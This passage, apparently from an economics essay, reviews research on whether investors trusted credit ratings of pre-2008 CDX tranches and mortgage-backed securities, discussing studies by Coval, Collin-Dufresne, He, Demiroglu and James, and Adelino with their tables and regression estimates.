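where *D/A* is the ratio of debt to assets, *β* the sensitivity of the assets to the market and *σ* the volatility of the company's own shocks. On each day from September 2004 to September 2007, they chose these three quantities so that the model matched the cost of insuring the whole basket and the usual behaviour of the companies' shares. They then simulated the 125 companies 10,000 times at every market level, worked out what each tranche would lose, and priced the losses with the option data.

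The senior tranches paid far too little by this standard. The model's spread was more than three times the actual one for the 7–10% tranche and four times for the 10–15% tranche. An investor in a AAA tranche could have earned a spread four to five times larger by selling insurance against a stock market crash, with similar exposure to the economy. The tranches' actual spreads were close to those on single companies' debt with the same rating. Coval and colleagues inferred that investors priced the tranches by their ratings, either because they did not appreciate the slump risk or because rules required them to hold highly rated bonds.

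The result could depend on guesses about crashes that no one has seen. They tested this by giving no value to money in any state where the market fell by more than 60%, and the tranches between 3% and 15% still looked overpriced. The estimate did vary, though. The June 2007 draft, with data to September 2006, put the compensation from options at nearly three times that of the AAA tranche. Their test can also show only that prices are inconsistent with each other. They accepted that either the tranches were mispriced or stock options and corporate bonds both were.

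### The reply from Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found the result puzzling because the hedge funds and investment banks that traded these CDX tranches were also active in the markets for options and credit default swaps, so they were unlikely to miss a fourfold difference. The earlier result also implied that the riskiest tranche, which speculators bought, had been too cheap.

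They traced the difference to the timing of defaults. Coval and colleagues had matched only the five-year cost of insuring the basket, but dealers also quoted it for one, two, three and four years. From September 2004 to September 2007, the cost averaged 14 basis points for one year and 20 for two. A model in which companies' own fortunes change only gradually gives about 1 and 7 basis points, because a healthy company can't drift into bankruptcy within a year. Investors were evidently charging for the chance that a single company would collapse suddenly, as after a fraud.

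When the model includes such collapses, the five-year cost of insurance still fixes the total losses, but more of them come from companies failing separately. Separate failures average out, so losses on the basket cluster around the expected 2.8% of its value. Their standard deviation drops from 6.8% to 2.7%, and far fewer outcomes reach the senior tranches. Defaults also come earlier, which raises the spread on the bottom tranche because its insurer has less time to collect the fee before the tranche is gone.

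The table gives average five-year spreads before the crisis, in basis points, as reported by Collin-Dufresne and colleagues. Their option data came from Credit Suisse and covered strike prices from 50% to 150% of the futures price. The last three columns give spreads from versions of their own model.

| Losses covered | Market | Model of Coval and colleagues | Gradual changes only | Sudden company collapses added | Market catastrophe also added |
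|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 1,496 | 914 | 659 | 1,668 | 1,495 |
| 3–7% | 117 | 267 | 223 | 104 | 78 |
| 7–10% | 28 | 150 | 133 | 20 | 26 |
| 10–15% | 14 | 87 | 89 | 12 | 18 |
| 15–30% | 7 | 28 | 42 | 5 | 12 |
| 30–100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In this table, Coval and colleagues' model overshoots the market by more than the factor of three or four they reported, but in the same direction.

The column for gradual changes is persuasive because it roughly reproduces the earlier result for the senior tranches, 133 against 150 and 89 against 87. Including sudden company collapses removes nearly all of the apparent mispricing. The version with those collapses and no market catastrophe is the cleanest test because it uses no information from tranche prices. It implies that the tranches between 7% and 30% paid slightly more than they needed to.

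The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers allowed for an 87% market crash and set its probability so that the model matched the price of the 30–100% tranche. They did not adjust the model to match the other tranches, and it still fit them fairly well, but it no longer relies on options alone to value a catastrophe. The fit was much worse from September 2007 to September 2008, when the 7–10% tranche paid 237 basis points on average and the full model gave 106.

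Seo and Wachter (2016) offer another answer to Coval and colleagues in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* In their model, the probability of an economic disaster varies over time. When fitted to option prices, the model also accounts for low senior spreads before the crisis.

On the narrow point the reply is the stronger paper, because it uses the short-term prices that the first model got badly wrong and shows how much depended on them. It doesn't establish that investors judged the risk of a slump correctly. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues say they offer no judgement on whether the absolute levels of prices were correct. If option traders also underestimated the chance of a crash, option and tranche prices would be consistent with each other but both wrong.

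### From company debt to mortgages

Both papers study company debt, so their conclusions may not transfer to mortgages. Coval and colleagues argued that the same logic applies to any pool of assets that do badly in a bad economy, including mortgages. The reply by Collin-Dufresne and colleagues transfers less easily, because it rests partly on the claim that sophisticated traders watched these prices all day. They themselves contrast the CDX index with the market for subprime CDOs, which others had described as opaque.

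Mortgage pools also depended on one industry, whereas the CDX companies came from many. Coval and colleagues thought that even the default of an entire industry was unlikely to cost the CDX basket 7%. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues treated the 125 companies as 60 pairs that failed together, their spread for the 7–10% tranche on a typical day barely changed, from 24 to 25 basis points. Sudden failures of single borrowers, which helped explain the pricing of the CDX tranches, matter much less to a pool of thousands of small loans that all depend on house prices. A AAA mortgage tranche probably needed more compensation for systematic risk than a CDX tranche with the same chance of default. Neither paper estimates how much more, and the stock market may be a poor guide because house prices and share prices need not fall together.

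### What the gap between the two markets can show

The extra yield on AAA mortgage tranches over AAA companies is roughly a sum:

$$\text{gap} = \text{early repayment} + \text{illiquidity} + \text{systematic risk} + \text{doubt}.$$

Each term is the difference between what buyers wanted on the tranche and on the company bond. In the examples above, early repayment came to about 20 basis points, illiquidity to 25 and systematic risk to as much as 13 or 14. Together they exceed the estimated gap of 10 to 30. These are illustrations, and AAA company bonds also carry some systematic risk, so the examples don't prove that buyers wanted no extra yield for doubting the rating. But they do show that a positive gap isn't evidence of doubt, because buyers with ordinary preferences who trusted the rating could have asked for all of it.

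A gap that is too small is more informative, because doubt would have widened it. If buyers accepted less than a fair price for the slump risk alone, then on average they were not also charging for the chance that the agency had made a mistake. The cost of insuring AAA commercial-mortgage bonds supports the same conclusion. Sellers of this insurance asked for 2 basis points a year, about what the default record of AAA companies would justify if failures came at random. That left almost nothing for slumps or distrust, although the extra cushion beneath that layer may have made it safer than a typical AAA bond.

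Even so, a spread that is too low doesn't establish that buyers believed a wrong rating. An investor can accept too low a spread on a tranche whose AAA rating is accurate by forgetting that its rare losses will come at the worst time. A buyer who needed the rating to satisfy a regulator might also have knowingly overpaid.

The average yield gap can't show how much buyers doubted the ratings, because it has many components and none has been measured for mortgages. Comparing AAA mortgage tranches of the same type and life is more promising, since it should cancel out most of the extra yield buyers wanted for illiquidity, early repayment and slumps.

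## Did tranches with the same rating sell at different yields?

Mortgage tranches with the same rating did sell at different yields, and some of the differences depended on the issuer. In their study, He and colleagues suspected that the agencies had given large issuers more generous ratings because those issuers could take a lot of business elsewhere. The ten largest issuers sold between 55% and 68% of all deals in each year from 2000 to 2006, and Countrywide, a mortgage lender, sold the most in each year from 2004 to 2006. If buyers shared this suspicion, they should have demanded a higher yield from Countrywide than from a small issuer for bonds with the same rating.

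### The yield on a large issuer's bonds

He and colleagues took ratings, coupons and expected lives from Bloomberg for MBS issued from 2000 to 2006. They could calculate a yield spread for 65,895 tranches, with a mean of 147 basis points and a median of 120. For a floating-rate tranche the spread was the margin over LIBOR or a similar rate, and for the others it was the coupon minus the yield on a Treasury bond of similar life. The regressions allow a separate constant for each type of coupon, which should remove most of the problem of mixing the two benchmarks. About a third of the tranches dropped out because other data were missing.

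They measured an issuer's size by its share of the number of deals sold in the previous year. They also needed a measure of how hot the market was, and used the fraction of all the bonds sold from 2000 to 2006 that came to market in a given year. This variable, HOT, rises from 5% in 2000 to 25% in 2006. The regression is roughly

$$\ln(\text{spread}) = \beta\,\text{share} + \gamma\,(\text{share}\times\text{HOT}) + \text{rating} + \text{year} + \text{controls}.$$

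The regression uses the logarithm of the spread, so its coefficients give proportional changes in the spread. A separate constant for each year accounts for changes that affected all spreads, such as the general narrowing before 2006. The controls include the tranche's size and expected life, the location of the houses and the issuer's own credit rating. He and his colleagues ran the regression separately for 25,129 AAA tranches and about 19,000 lower-rated ones.

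For the AAA tranches, *β* was −1.23 and *γ* was 9.90. An issuer with a 10% share in 2006 therefore had a log spread that was higher than a tiny issuer's by

$$-1.23\times0.10+9.90\times0.25\times0.10\approx0.12,$$

which means a spread 12 to 13% higher. Lower-rated tranches from the same issuer paid about 10% more.

The same calculation for 2000, with HOT at 5%, gives −0.07, so a large issuer would have paid slightly less than a small one. The effect changes sign when HOT is about 12%. He and colleagues report no significant difference outside the boom years, so buyers did not habitually charge large issuers more.

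Large issuers may differ from small ones in lasting ways that the controls miss, so He and colleagues added issuer fixed effects (a separate constant for each issuer). The estimate then depends on how an issuer's yields changed as its market share and the market changed. With these fixed effects, the premium for a 10% share in 2006 was about 10% for AAA tranches and 17% for lower-rated ones.

The AAA result is weaker than it looks, though. In the version with fixed effects, the same calculation gives a premium of 5% in 2000, so only half of the 10% is related to the boom. After adding controls for deal structure and the number of ratings, the 2006 premium falls to about 6%, and its link to the boom is no longer statistically significant. The lower-rated result holds under all these changes. Both results also rely on only seven values of HOT, one for each year, so any other difference between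 large and small issuers that grew from 2000 to 2006 could have produced the same pattern.

### How many basis points the premium was worth

He et al. calculate the AAA premium as 19 basis points by taking 13% of the mean spread, which is 147 basis points. But that mean covers every rating, and AAA tranches paid lower spreads than the rest, so 19 basis points is probably too high.

Adelino's average AAA spread of 122 basis points is a better starting point, but it measures floating-rate tranches against Treasuries. With a swap spread of 50 basis points and his 39% share of floaters, the average on He and colleagues' measure would be about 102. A premium of 12 to 13% is then about 13 basis points, and the 10% and 6% estimates become about 10 and 6 basis points. These figures are rough, since Adelino's sample covers 2003 to 2007, but 19 basis points is almost certainly too high. On a $10 million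 holding, the difference between 19 and 6 basis points is $13,000 a year.

Another difficulty is that the logarithm implies a larger effect in basis points for tranches with wider spreads. A large issuer's AAA floater that would otherwise pay 30 basis points over LIBOR pays about 4 more, while a fixed-rate tranche that would otherwise pay 155 over Treasuries pays about 20 more. If the two tranches come from the same deal and have equal claims on the same loans, a buyer who doubts the rating should want about the same number of extra basis points on both. An average in basis points therefore hides large differences between tranches that the model assumes but that may not exist in the data.

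### What else moved the yield

The regression also shows which other features led buyers to demand higher spreads. The table gives estimates from the version that controls for deal structure and the number of ratings, without issuer fixed effects. The figures are changes in the spread for tranches with the same rating, with the coefficients interpreted as percentages, as in He and colleagues' paper.

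| Feature | AAA tranches | Lower-rated tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer with a 10% share in 2006, compared with a tiny one | 11% higher | 10% higher |
| Cushion thinner by 10% of the deal | 7% higher | 3% higher |
| One rating instead of three | 9% higher, not significant | 7% higher, not significant |
| Two ratings instead of three | 7% higher, not significant | 4% higher |
| Agencies disagreed | Cannot arise in this sample | 11% higher |
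| Twice as many tranches in the deal | 10% higher | 1% higher, not significant |
| 10 points more of the pool in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada | 3% higher | 1% higher, not significant |
| Same company made the loans and collects the payments | 6% higher | 4% lower |
| Issuer is a bank or thrift (savings bank): change after July 2004 | 16% higher | 19% higher |

He and colleagues interpret the effect of a thin cushion as a sign that buyers distrusted the agencies. This makes some sense, because the agencies were supposed to fit each cushion to its pool, so a buyer who trusted the rating would not care how thick the cushion was.

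The yield differences among AAA tranches may instead reflect the risk of early repayment. The deals with the thinnest cushions held the loans of the strongest borrowers, who find it easiest to refinance when rates fall, so investors in those deals needed more compensation for that risk. The regression by He and colleagues can't distinguish planned tranches from support tranches because, unlike Adelino's, it controls only for whether the coupon was fixed, floating or variable.

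The number of tranches in a deal probably has the same problem. Doubling it raised the AAA spread by 10% but the lower-rated spread by only about 1%. He and colleagues suggest that buyers were suspicious of complicated deals, but buyers who feared that complexity was hiding bad loans should have demanded a larger increase in spread on the lower-rated tranches, which bear the losses first. Planned and support tranches were almost all AAA, so the pattern looks more like payment for repayment risk. The same goes for the share of loans in the four states with the biggest housing booms and busts, since that share also had little effect on lower-rated spreads. He and colleagues admit that the importance of those states may be obvious only in hindsight.

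The effect of issuer size appears in both groups, and with issuer fixed effects it is larger for the lower-rated tranches, as we would expect if buyers were worried about losses.

Banks' tranches became relatively more expensive to sell after July 2004, when regulators exempted banks and thrifts from an accounting rule, making it easier to keep securitised assets off their balance sheets. The table shows the change. Before the exemption, bank issuers paid a little less than other issuers on AAA tranches and about 14% less on lower-rated ones. Afterwards, they paid about 9% and 6% more than other issuers, respectively. He and colleagues think that banks began to securitise more aggressively and that buyers noticed.

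### The price of a missing rating

About 66% of the tranches had two ratings, 19% had one and 14% had all three. A tranche with fewer than three ratings is more likely to result from ratings shopping, so a wary buyer should want a higher yield on it, even if every published rating is the agency's honest opinion.

Among lower-rated tranches, those with one rating paid about 7% more than those with three, and those with two paid 4 or 5% more, which fits that account. With issuer fixed effects, the figures are 9% and 4%, both statistically significant. The estimates for AAA tranches are about as large but too imprecise to rule out zero, so there is only weak evidence that buyers of AAA bonds demanded extra yield because of ratings shopping.

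Disagreement between agencies mattered more. Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave different grades to 13% of the tranches that had more than one rating, and these paid about 10% more than tranches with the same average grade whose ratings agreed. The comparison by He and colleagues covers only tranches below AAA, because they counted a tranche as AAA only if every agency that rated it gave it AAA.

Part of the disagreement premium may come from averaging the ratings. Suppose one agency rates a tranche AA and another rates it BBB, and each is equally likely to be right. On Adelino's estimates, AA tranches should pay 17 basis points more than AAA and BBB tranches 130 more, so this tranche should pay about 74 more. A tranche that both agencies rate A has the same average grade but should pay only 47 more than AAA. Because the yield gaps between grades widen as ratings fall, uncertainty about the grade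 raises the fair yield even when buyers think both agencies are competent. The effect would be much smaller for disagreements of a notch or two.

These estimates suggest that ratings shopping saved issuers money. A lower-rated tranche with two ratings that disagree pays a spread 15% higher than one with three matching ratings, 4% for the missing rating and 11% for the disagreement. If the issuer publishes only the better rating, the spread is 7% higher instead, and the tranche also moves up to a better grade. On a spread of 200 basis points, the saving is about 16 basis points before counting the better grade. He and colleagues leave open why every issuer didn't do this, but suggest that an unfamiliar issuer may gain more from showing all three ratings. In their data, 22% of small issuers' tranches between 2004 and 2006 had all three ratings, compared with 12% of large issuers'. Small issuers'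 ratings also disagreed more often, 21% of the time against 14%, as one would expect if large issuers were better at hiding or preventing unfavorable ratings.

### Deals in which the lender kept a stake

In some deals, the company that put the deal together (the sponsor) had also made the loans. In others, the sponsor was an investment bank that bought the loans from lenders it had no ties to. Demiroglu and James (2009), in *Works of Friction?*, studied whether buyers demanded different yields on the two kinds of deal. All the loans in one Countrywide deal, CWALT 2007-24, came from Countrywide's own subsidiaries. Bear Stearns Alt-A Trust 2006-4 held loans from Countrywide and at least five other lenders, none part of Bear Stearns. The sponsor usually kept the lowest slice, at least at first, so a lender that sponsored its own deal stood to lose money if its borrowers defaulted and had more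 reason to check them.

The study covers 526 deals from 2003 to 2007, worth about $375 billion. The deals held Alt-A loans, which went to people with fairly good credit records but often little proof of income. The sponsor had made all the loans in 56% of the deals, some in 24%, and none in 20%.

Demiroglu and James regressed the average yield of each deal's bonds on the share of its loans that the sponsor's own companies had made, using 382 deals. Unlike He and colleagues, they could control for borrowers' credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, mortgage rates, documentation and loan type. They also controlled for the year and past house-price growth. Deals in which the sponsor had made every loan yielded 10 basis points less than those in which it had made none. A one-standard-deviation increase in the sponsor's share was associated with a yield 4 or 5 basis points lower.

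This test does not hold the rating fixed, since the yield is an average over all the bonds in the deal, but this matters little. Deals with no loans from the sponsor had an AAA share 0.83 percentage points smaller than deals with only the sponsor's loans. Even if that 0.83% of the deal had been BBB bonds paying 130 basis points more than AAA, it would have raised the average yield by only 1.1 basis points. The other 9 or so basis points of the yield gap must come from tranches with similar ratings that paid different yields, or from differences in the type and life of the bonds.

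The smaller AAA share also shows that the agencies had taken the lender's incentives into account. Buyers still demanded extra yield, and later losses justified it. By August 2009, deals with none of the sponsor's own loans had lost 4.4% of their original balance, compared with 2.1% for deals with only its loans. Allowing for the borrowers' characteristics and the fall in house prices reduced the gap to 0.76 percentage points. The gap was wider in deals with more undocumented loans, where a careful lender could learn the most beyond what was in the data. Smaller gaps already existed in July 2006, before the crash.

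Still, the yield regression has some odd results. Deals in which the sponsor had made only some of the loans paid 13 basis points more than deals in which it had made all of them. Deals in which it had made none paid only 10 basis points more, although they had somewhat more foreclosures than the deals in which it had made some. Yields were 16 basis points lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in a pool's loan-to-value ratio, perhaps because the mortgage rate, which is also in the regression, already reflects that risk. A pool made up entirely of adjustable-rate loans later lost 2.8 percentage points more than one with only fixed-rate loans, but buyers had not demanded a significantly higher yield for it. The 10-basis-point premium therefore shows that buyers noticed who had made the loans, but it is weak evidence of how well they priced the risk.

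The evidence on servicers, the companies that collect the monthly payments, is contradictory. In the published version of *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?*, Demiroglu and James (2012) report lower initial yields when the lender had ties to either the sponsor or the servicer. A lender that will have to pursue its own borrowers for payment has an incentive to choose them well. But the AAA tranches studied by He and colleagues paid about 6% more if the same company made and serviced the loans, and they suggest that a separate servicer acts as a check on the lender. Their lower-rated tranches paid 4% less in the same situation, which agrees with Demiroglu and James. One study covers only Alt-A loans and the other covers all kinds. Demiroglu and James's 2009 draft also reported no significant link between servicing and yields.

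### The same test in Britain

Fabozzi and Vink (2012), in *Determinants of Primary Market Spreads on U.K. Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities*, found that the level of subordination and the type of loan in the pool, which agencies use to set ratings, both had a significant effect on the yield of new British deals after controlling for the rating. They concluded that investors did not rely exclusively on ratings.

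Thin subordination might have raised American AAA yields because prime borrowers refinance quickly, rather than because investors worried about losses. Refinancing mattered much less in Europe, so the effect of subordination on British yields is more likely to reflect concern about losses.

But buyers there used the same information as the agencies and gave it more weight than the agencies did when assigning letter grades. They may have thought the agencies were wrong, or just that the grades left out detail they wanted.

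### Worse loans or a doubtful rating

He and colleagues would like to compare identical pools sold by issuers of different sizes, but they acknowledge that they can't. They know less about the loans than the agencies did, and if agencies were lenient with large issuers, those issuers would have put worse loans into their deals.

They argue that this doesn't matter much for yields. If the agencies did their job, the rating should capture all the risk, and the issuer's size should add nothing. Their argument depends mostly on this assumption, which is too strong because every grade covers a range of risks. If large issuers' loans were a little worse, and buyers could see that, the yields in the study would be the same even if no agency had favoured any issuer.

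This explanation works well for lower-rated tranches. Adelino's BBB tranches paid about 83 basis points more than his single-A tranches. The two grades are three notches apart, so one notch is worth about 28 basis points. A 10% premium on a spread of 200 basis points is 20 basis points, so the difference in spread between large and small issuers could fit within a single notch.

The AAA range is much narrower. The formula of Coval and colleagues implies at most about 15 basis points of extra yield for a bond with the default record of AAA companies, and none for a tranche that could never default. If large issuers paid 13 basis points more on AAA tranches and the rating was right, their tranches would have had to be barely AAA while small issuers' were almost perfectly safe. That is implausible, so a premium of that size would suggest that investors doubted the rating or that the premium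 reflected something unrelated to default. A premium of 6 basis points would fit easily within the AAA range. The estimate closest to 6 has the most controls but is the least certain.

Buyers often limit how much they hold from a single issuer, which could have raised large issuers' yields for reasons unrelated to default. In 2006 Countrywide had to find buyers for far more bonds than a small issuer did, and may have had to offer higher yields to attract investors who already held many of its bonds. The study controls for the size of each tranche but not for how much of the issuer's debt investors already held. This explanation would fit the boom-year pattern as well as distrust of the ratings does.

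The structure of the deals weakly supports the claim of leniency toward large issuers. Between 2004 and 2006, the median large-issuer deal was 94% AAA by value and the median small-issuer deal 88%. In the regressions without fixed effects, an issuer with a 10% market share got an extra 1.5 to 2% of its deal rated AAA, or $15 million to $20 million on a $1 billion deal. The link disappears with issuer fixed effects, although He and colleagues think those remove too much, because the same companies were large throughout. A bigger AAA share might also reflect better loans, but the loan characteristics they could observe suggest the opposite. Large issuers' pools were slightly more concentrated in a few states and had more loans in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada (47% against 45% in the boom).

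He and colleagues think loan quality explains the yield results. The effect of issuer size hardly changed when they controlled for subordination, the number of ratings and the complexity of the deal, so they infer that large issuers sold worse loans and that lenient ratings let them do so. But buyers could have reacted to the worse loans without thinking about the agencies. In the 2011 version, they concluded that large issuers received more favourable ratings. The abstract of the 2012 article says that the results "suggest" investors priced the risk of ratings inflation, which is closer to what the evidence can support. Prices of large issuers' boom-year tranches later fell further, but this would have happened whether buyers had spotted bad loans or bad ratings.

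Demiroglu and James control for credit scores and documentation and still find a yield difference, which helps to rule out the simplest version of the loan-quality explanation. Buyers were demanding extra yield for the chance that a lender had been careless in ways the data didn't record. But this was suspicion of the lender rather than of the rating, and the agencies shared it, since they allowed these deals a smaller share of AAA bonds.

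The results for missing ratings come closest to showing that investors doubted the ratings themselves. Leaving out Fitch's rating doesn't change the loans in the pool, so a buyer who wants more yield because of it must be wondering what Fitch would have said and treating the published ratings as a favourable selection. A missing rating is also a clue that the pool is bad, but only to a buyer who suspects that the other ratings are too generous. The results for disagreements between agencies are weaker evidence of doubt, because buyers who trusted all the agencies would also pay less when they were unsure which was right.

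A cleaner test compares ratings of the same borrower by agencies that issuers pay and agencies that investors pay. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) did this for company bonds and found higher yields where the issuer-paid rating was more favourable than the investor-paid one. Buyers gave less weight to the issuer-paid rating, but they may have thought only that the other agencies were better informed, not that the issuer-paid agencies were biased. He and colleagues had no investor-paid benchmark for mortgage tranches, because issuers paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

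## Did yields predict which tranches would fail?

Buyers demanded different yields on mortgage tranches with the same rating, but they may have been pricing the wrong risks. Adelino tested this by comparing the yields at which the bonds first sold with downgrades through September 2008, by which time the agencies had downgraded tranches of every grade. Higher yields were associated with more downgrades, except among AAA tranches, where he found no link. The AAA result matters more than the results for other grades because most of the money was in AAA bonds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

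### How the test works

Adelino started with 87,017 tranches issued from 2003 to 2007. He dropped those with missing coupons, sizes or ratings, and a few types whose coupons he couldn't compare with the rest, which left 67,412 tranches from 5,712 deals. He then collected every rating change through September 2008.

He counted a tranche as downgraded if its average rating had fallen by at least one full letter grade, for example from AA to A. He couldn't observe missed payments, so he counted a tranche as in default when its rating fell to CC or lower. More than 40% of companies with that rating default within a year, according to Moody's.

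Almost all the downgrades came in little more than a year. By June 2007 the agencies had downgraded almost nothing. By December they had downgraded 22% of the tranches issued in 2006, and by September 2008, 62%. Among AAA tranches from all five years, the share downgraded rose from 0.5% to 16% between December 2007 and September 2008. Previously, about 1% of AAA structured bonds had been downgraded in a normal year.

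His model is the logit equation from the first section. It has a separate constant for each rating, so it tests whether the rating is a "sufficient statistic" for the risk. If it were, yields wouldn't help predict which single-A tranches would fail.

Adelino also gave separate constants to tranches with split ratings, such as AA from one agency and AA- from another, so buyers get no credit in his test for noticing that the agencies disagreed. He controlled for the quarter of issue, the expected life and the type of security. He deliberately left out everything about the loans, including credit scores and whether the borrowers were subprime. If he had included those data, the test would have measured only what buyers knew beyond them. Instead, it gives buyers credit for using any information, public or private, that the agencies had ignored or underweighted.

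A typical deal had six or seven AAA tranches, and those last in line for payment paid higher yields and got into trouble more often. Any buyer who had read the payment order could see that, so it proves little that yields predicted trouble among these tranches. In his stricter tests, Adelino kept only the lowest-ranking AAA tranche in each pool of loans, 11,802 in all, to see whether buyers could tell weak deals from strong ones.

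The method assumes that buyers in 2005 could reasonably have priced the risk of a national fall in house prices, and that some tranches were visibly more exposed to it than others. If either assumption is false, yields could fail to predict downgrades even if buyers were careful. Adelino can't test the first assumption directly, but he cites pre-crisis industry reports that treated house prices as central to the performance of mortgage bonds.

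### The link below AAA

Adelino compared tranches at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the yield spread, about 105 basis points apart. With all ratings pooled, the higher-yielding tranche was 3.4 percentage points more likely to have lost a letter grade by the end of 2007, an 18% increase relative to the average chance of 18.8%. By September 2008 the difference was 6.0 points on an average of 49.4%, or 12%. For default, it was 0.8 points on 2.4% by the end of 2007 (33%) and 2.4 points on 10.4% by September 2008 (23%).

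The proportional effect was larger at the earlier date for both outcomes, so yields predicted early failures better than later ones. Buyers seem to have recognised the worst deals but had less idea which of the others would fail in a deep slump.

The link between high yields and later downgrades is statistically very strong, but it would not have helped an investor much. By Adelino's estimate, the agencies would have downgraded about 52 of every 100 high-yielding tranches and 46 of every 100 low-yielding tranches with the same rating, type and date of issue.

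Adelino's estimate, a 0.57-percentage-point increase in the chance of a downgrade for every 10 basis points of spread, probably understates the link between buyers' doubts and later trouble, because most of the variation in yields had nothing to do with default. Suppose every 10 basis points charged for default risk went with a 3-point increase in the chance of a downgrade, but only a fifth of the variation in spreads within a rating came from default risk. If the rest were noise, a regression on the whole spread would find a fifth of the true effect, or 0.6 points per 10 basis points, which is close to Adelino's estimate. The one-fifth is invented, but the example shows how repayment risk and badly measured yields could hide considerable skill in judging default risk.

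The comparison also holds only among tranches issued in the same quarter. Across years, the relationship reversed. The average spread fell by 78 basis points between 2003 and 2006, while the share of tranches downgraded by September 2008 rose from 7% to 62%. Anyone who used the average yield to judge which year's bonds were safest would have picked the worst year in the sample. Some of the rise in downgrades was bad luck for the later buyers, since borrowers from 2003 had already gained from years of rising house prices and could refinance before the crash. Spreads were also falling across the bond market.

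Adelino found that, within each year, tranches with higher yields were still more likely to be downgraded. For deals from 2005, a spread 100 basis points wider was associated with an 8.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a downgrade by September 2008. The increase was 5.2 points for 2006 and 4.5 for 2007, compared with 4.1 for 2004 and a statistically insignificant 0.7 for 2003. He concludes that buyers did not rely more heavily on ratings as the boom went on.

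### When yields and ratings disagreed

Adelino then looked for cases in which yields and ratings ranked tranches in opposite orders. For each quarter, he pooled the tranches from two adjacent grades, such as A and BBB, and sorted them by yield. He kept the A tranches that paid more than the median and an equal number of BBB tranches that paid less. Every A tranche in this group therefore had a higher yield than every BBB tranche, implying more risk despite the better rating.

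At the lower grades, yields predicted downgrades better than ratings did. Where A tranches yielded more than BBB ones, the agencies later downgraded the A tranches 11 percentage points more often, or 4 points after controls for type and expected life. Among only the most extreme disagreements between yields and ratings, the gap was 26 points, or 16 with controls. The comparison of BBB with BB tranches gave similar results, though some of the differences disappear with controls.

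Ratings did better among the highest-rated tranches. In the median comparison, the agencies downgraded AAA tranches 25 percentage points less often than AA ones, or 7 points less often with controls. AA tranches also did better than single-A ones. The ratings' advantage shrank as yields and ratings disagreed more. In the most extreme cases, the agencies downgraded AAA tranches more often than AA ones, by 5 points without controls and 35 points with them. This last result is weak evidence because it depends heavily on the controls and the sample had fallen from 9,429 tranches to 317.

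Even the clear results at the lower grades need careful interpretation. Adelino's measure counts a failure if an A tranche falls to BBB but none if a BBB tranche stays at BBB, although both end up with the same rating. The results therefore show that the A ratings were less reliable in these cases, not necessarily that the A tranches were worse bonds. Adelino also acknowledges that he designed the test to bring out the information in yields. He expects ratings would do very well in the reverse test, which would compare bonds with similar yields and different ratings.

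### The missing link for AAA tranches

The table gives Adelino's results for each grade, including only the lowest-ranking tranches for AAA. The "increase" columns compare tranches at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the spread within the grade. The default regressions leave out groups of tranches in which nothing defaulted, so the default shares are higher than in the full sample.

| Rating at issue | Downgraded by September 2008 | Increase, percentage points | In default | Increase, percentage points |
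|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 19.5% | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| AA | 48.4% | 2.8 | 3.0% | 2.2 |
| A | 60.7% | 3.9 | 8.1% | 3.1 |
| BBB | 68.7% | 6.3 | 24.8% | 6.3 |
| BB | 84.9% | 5.8 | 56.5% | 7.7 |

For AAA tranches, a spread 100 basis points wider went with a 0.09-percentage-point increase in the chance of a downgrade, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.4 to +1.6. For the lower grades, the increase was between 5.1 and 6.3 points. The AAA sample was large enough to detect a link of that size, since the confidence interval excludes it and thousands of AAA tranches had been downgraded.

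Because AAA yields were the hardest to measure, Adelino also tested floating-rate tranches separately, using their margins over LIBOR without conversion. AAA floaters with higher margins were more likely to be downgraded at the end of 2007, but less likely in March and June 2008. In September there was no significant link. For floaters below AAA, higher margins were associated with a greater likelihood of downgrade at all four dates.

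He also tried to remove noise from the AAA spreads by replacing each one with the part he could predict from the spreads on the AA, single-A and BBB tranches in the same deal. This removes the effect of an odd coupon on one AAA tranche but keeps anything that buyers believed about the whole pool. It made little difference for floaters. A third check took account of when each downgrade happened. Below AAA, an extra 100 basis points of spread raised the risk of a downgrade in any given quarter by 24%. For AAA tranches it lowered the risk by 5%, which is not statistically significant.

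### Exceptions to the AAA result

One of Adelino's results doesn't fit his conclusion that AAA yields did not predict downgrades. When he divided the deals into four groups by size, AAA yields did predict downgrades in the group with the largest deals, by 5.4 points for every 100 basis points of yield, but not in the other three. He suggests that checking a pool costs about the same whatever its size, so buyers checked the pools where they could buy the most bonds.

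The other exception is fixed-rate AAA tranches in the last quarter of Adelino's data. Until June 2008 the agencies had downgraded only 1.5% of them, too few for a fair test. By September they had downgraded 16%, and yields then predicted which ones. Each extra 100 basis points of yield went with a 7.3-point higher chance of downgrade, close to the 8.6 points for fixed-rate tranches below AAA. When Adelino replaced the AAA spreads with the part he could predict from the deal's lower tranches, the estimate was 8.4 points. A linear version of the regression gave only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the result depends on the method.

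A bigger problem is the clear pattern in Adelino's estimates for September 2008, when there were the most downgrades to predict. He thought the results by year of issue added little, because no year showed a consistent link at every date.

| Year of issue | AAA tranches in the test | Downgraded by September 2008 | Change in the chance of a downgrade per 100 basis points of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
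| 2003 | 1,146 | 6% | 4.6 points lower |
| 2004 | 2,380 | 4% | 7.6 points lower |
| 2005 | 2,985 | 10% | 4.4 points higher |
| 2006 | 2,533 | 43% | 18.2 points higher |
| 2007 | 1,710 | 44% | 12.1 points higher |

All five estimates are statistically significant. Of the roughly 2,300 tranches here that the agencies had downgraded, about 2,100 came from 2005 to 2007, when higher yields went with more downgrades. The overall estimate of zero therefore averages a positive link in those years and a negative link in years with few downgrades. Spreads varied more in 2003 and 2004, which may have given those years disproportionate weight in the average.

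The evidence is too weak to conclude that AAA buyers in the boom could tell which tranches would fail. For the 2006 tranches, the estimate was 18.6 points in the wrong direction in March 2008, close to zero in June and 18.2 points in the right direction in September. Buyers' judgements at the time of sale can't have changed in those six months. The agencies may have downgraded one kind of mortgage bond at a time, starting with subprime deals, whose short-lived AAA floaters paid narrow spreads. Because Adelino left out the type of loan, downgrades concentrated in one type could reverse the sign of his estimate. If this conjecture is right, neither the March nor the September figure reliably measures buyers' skill.

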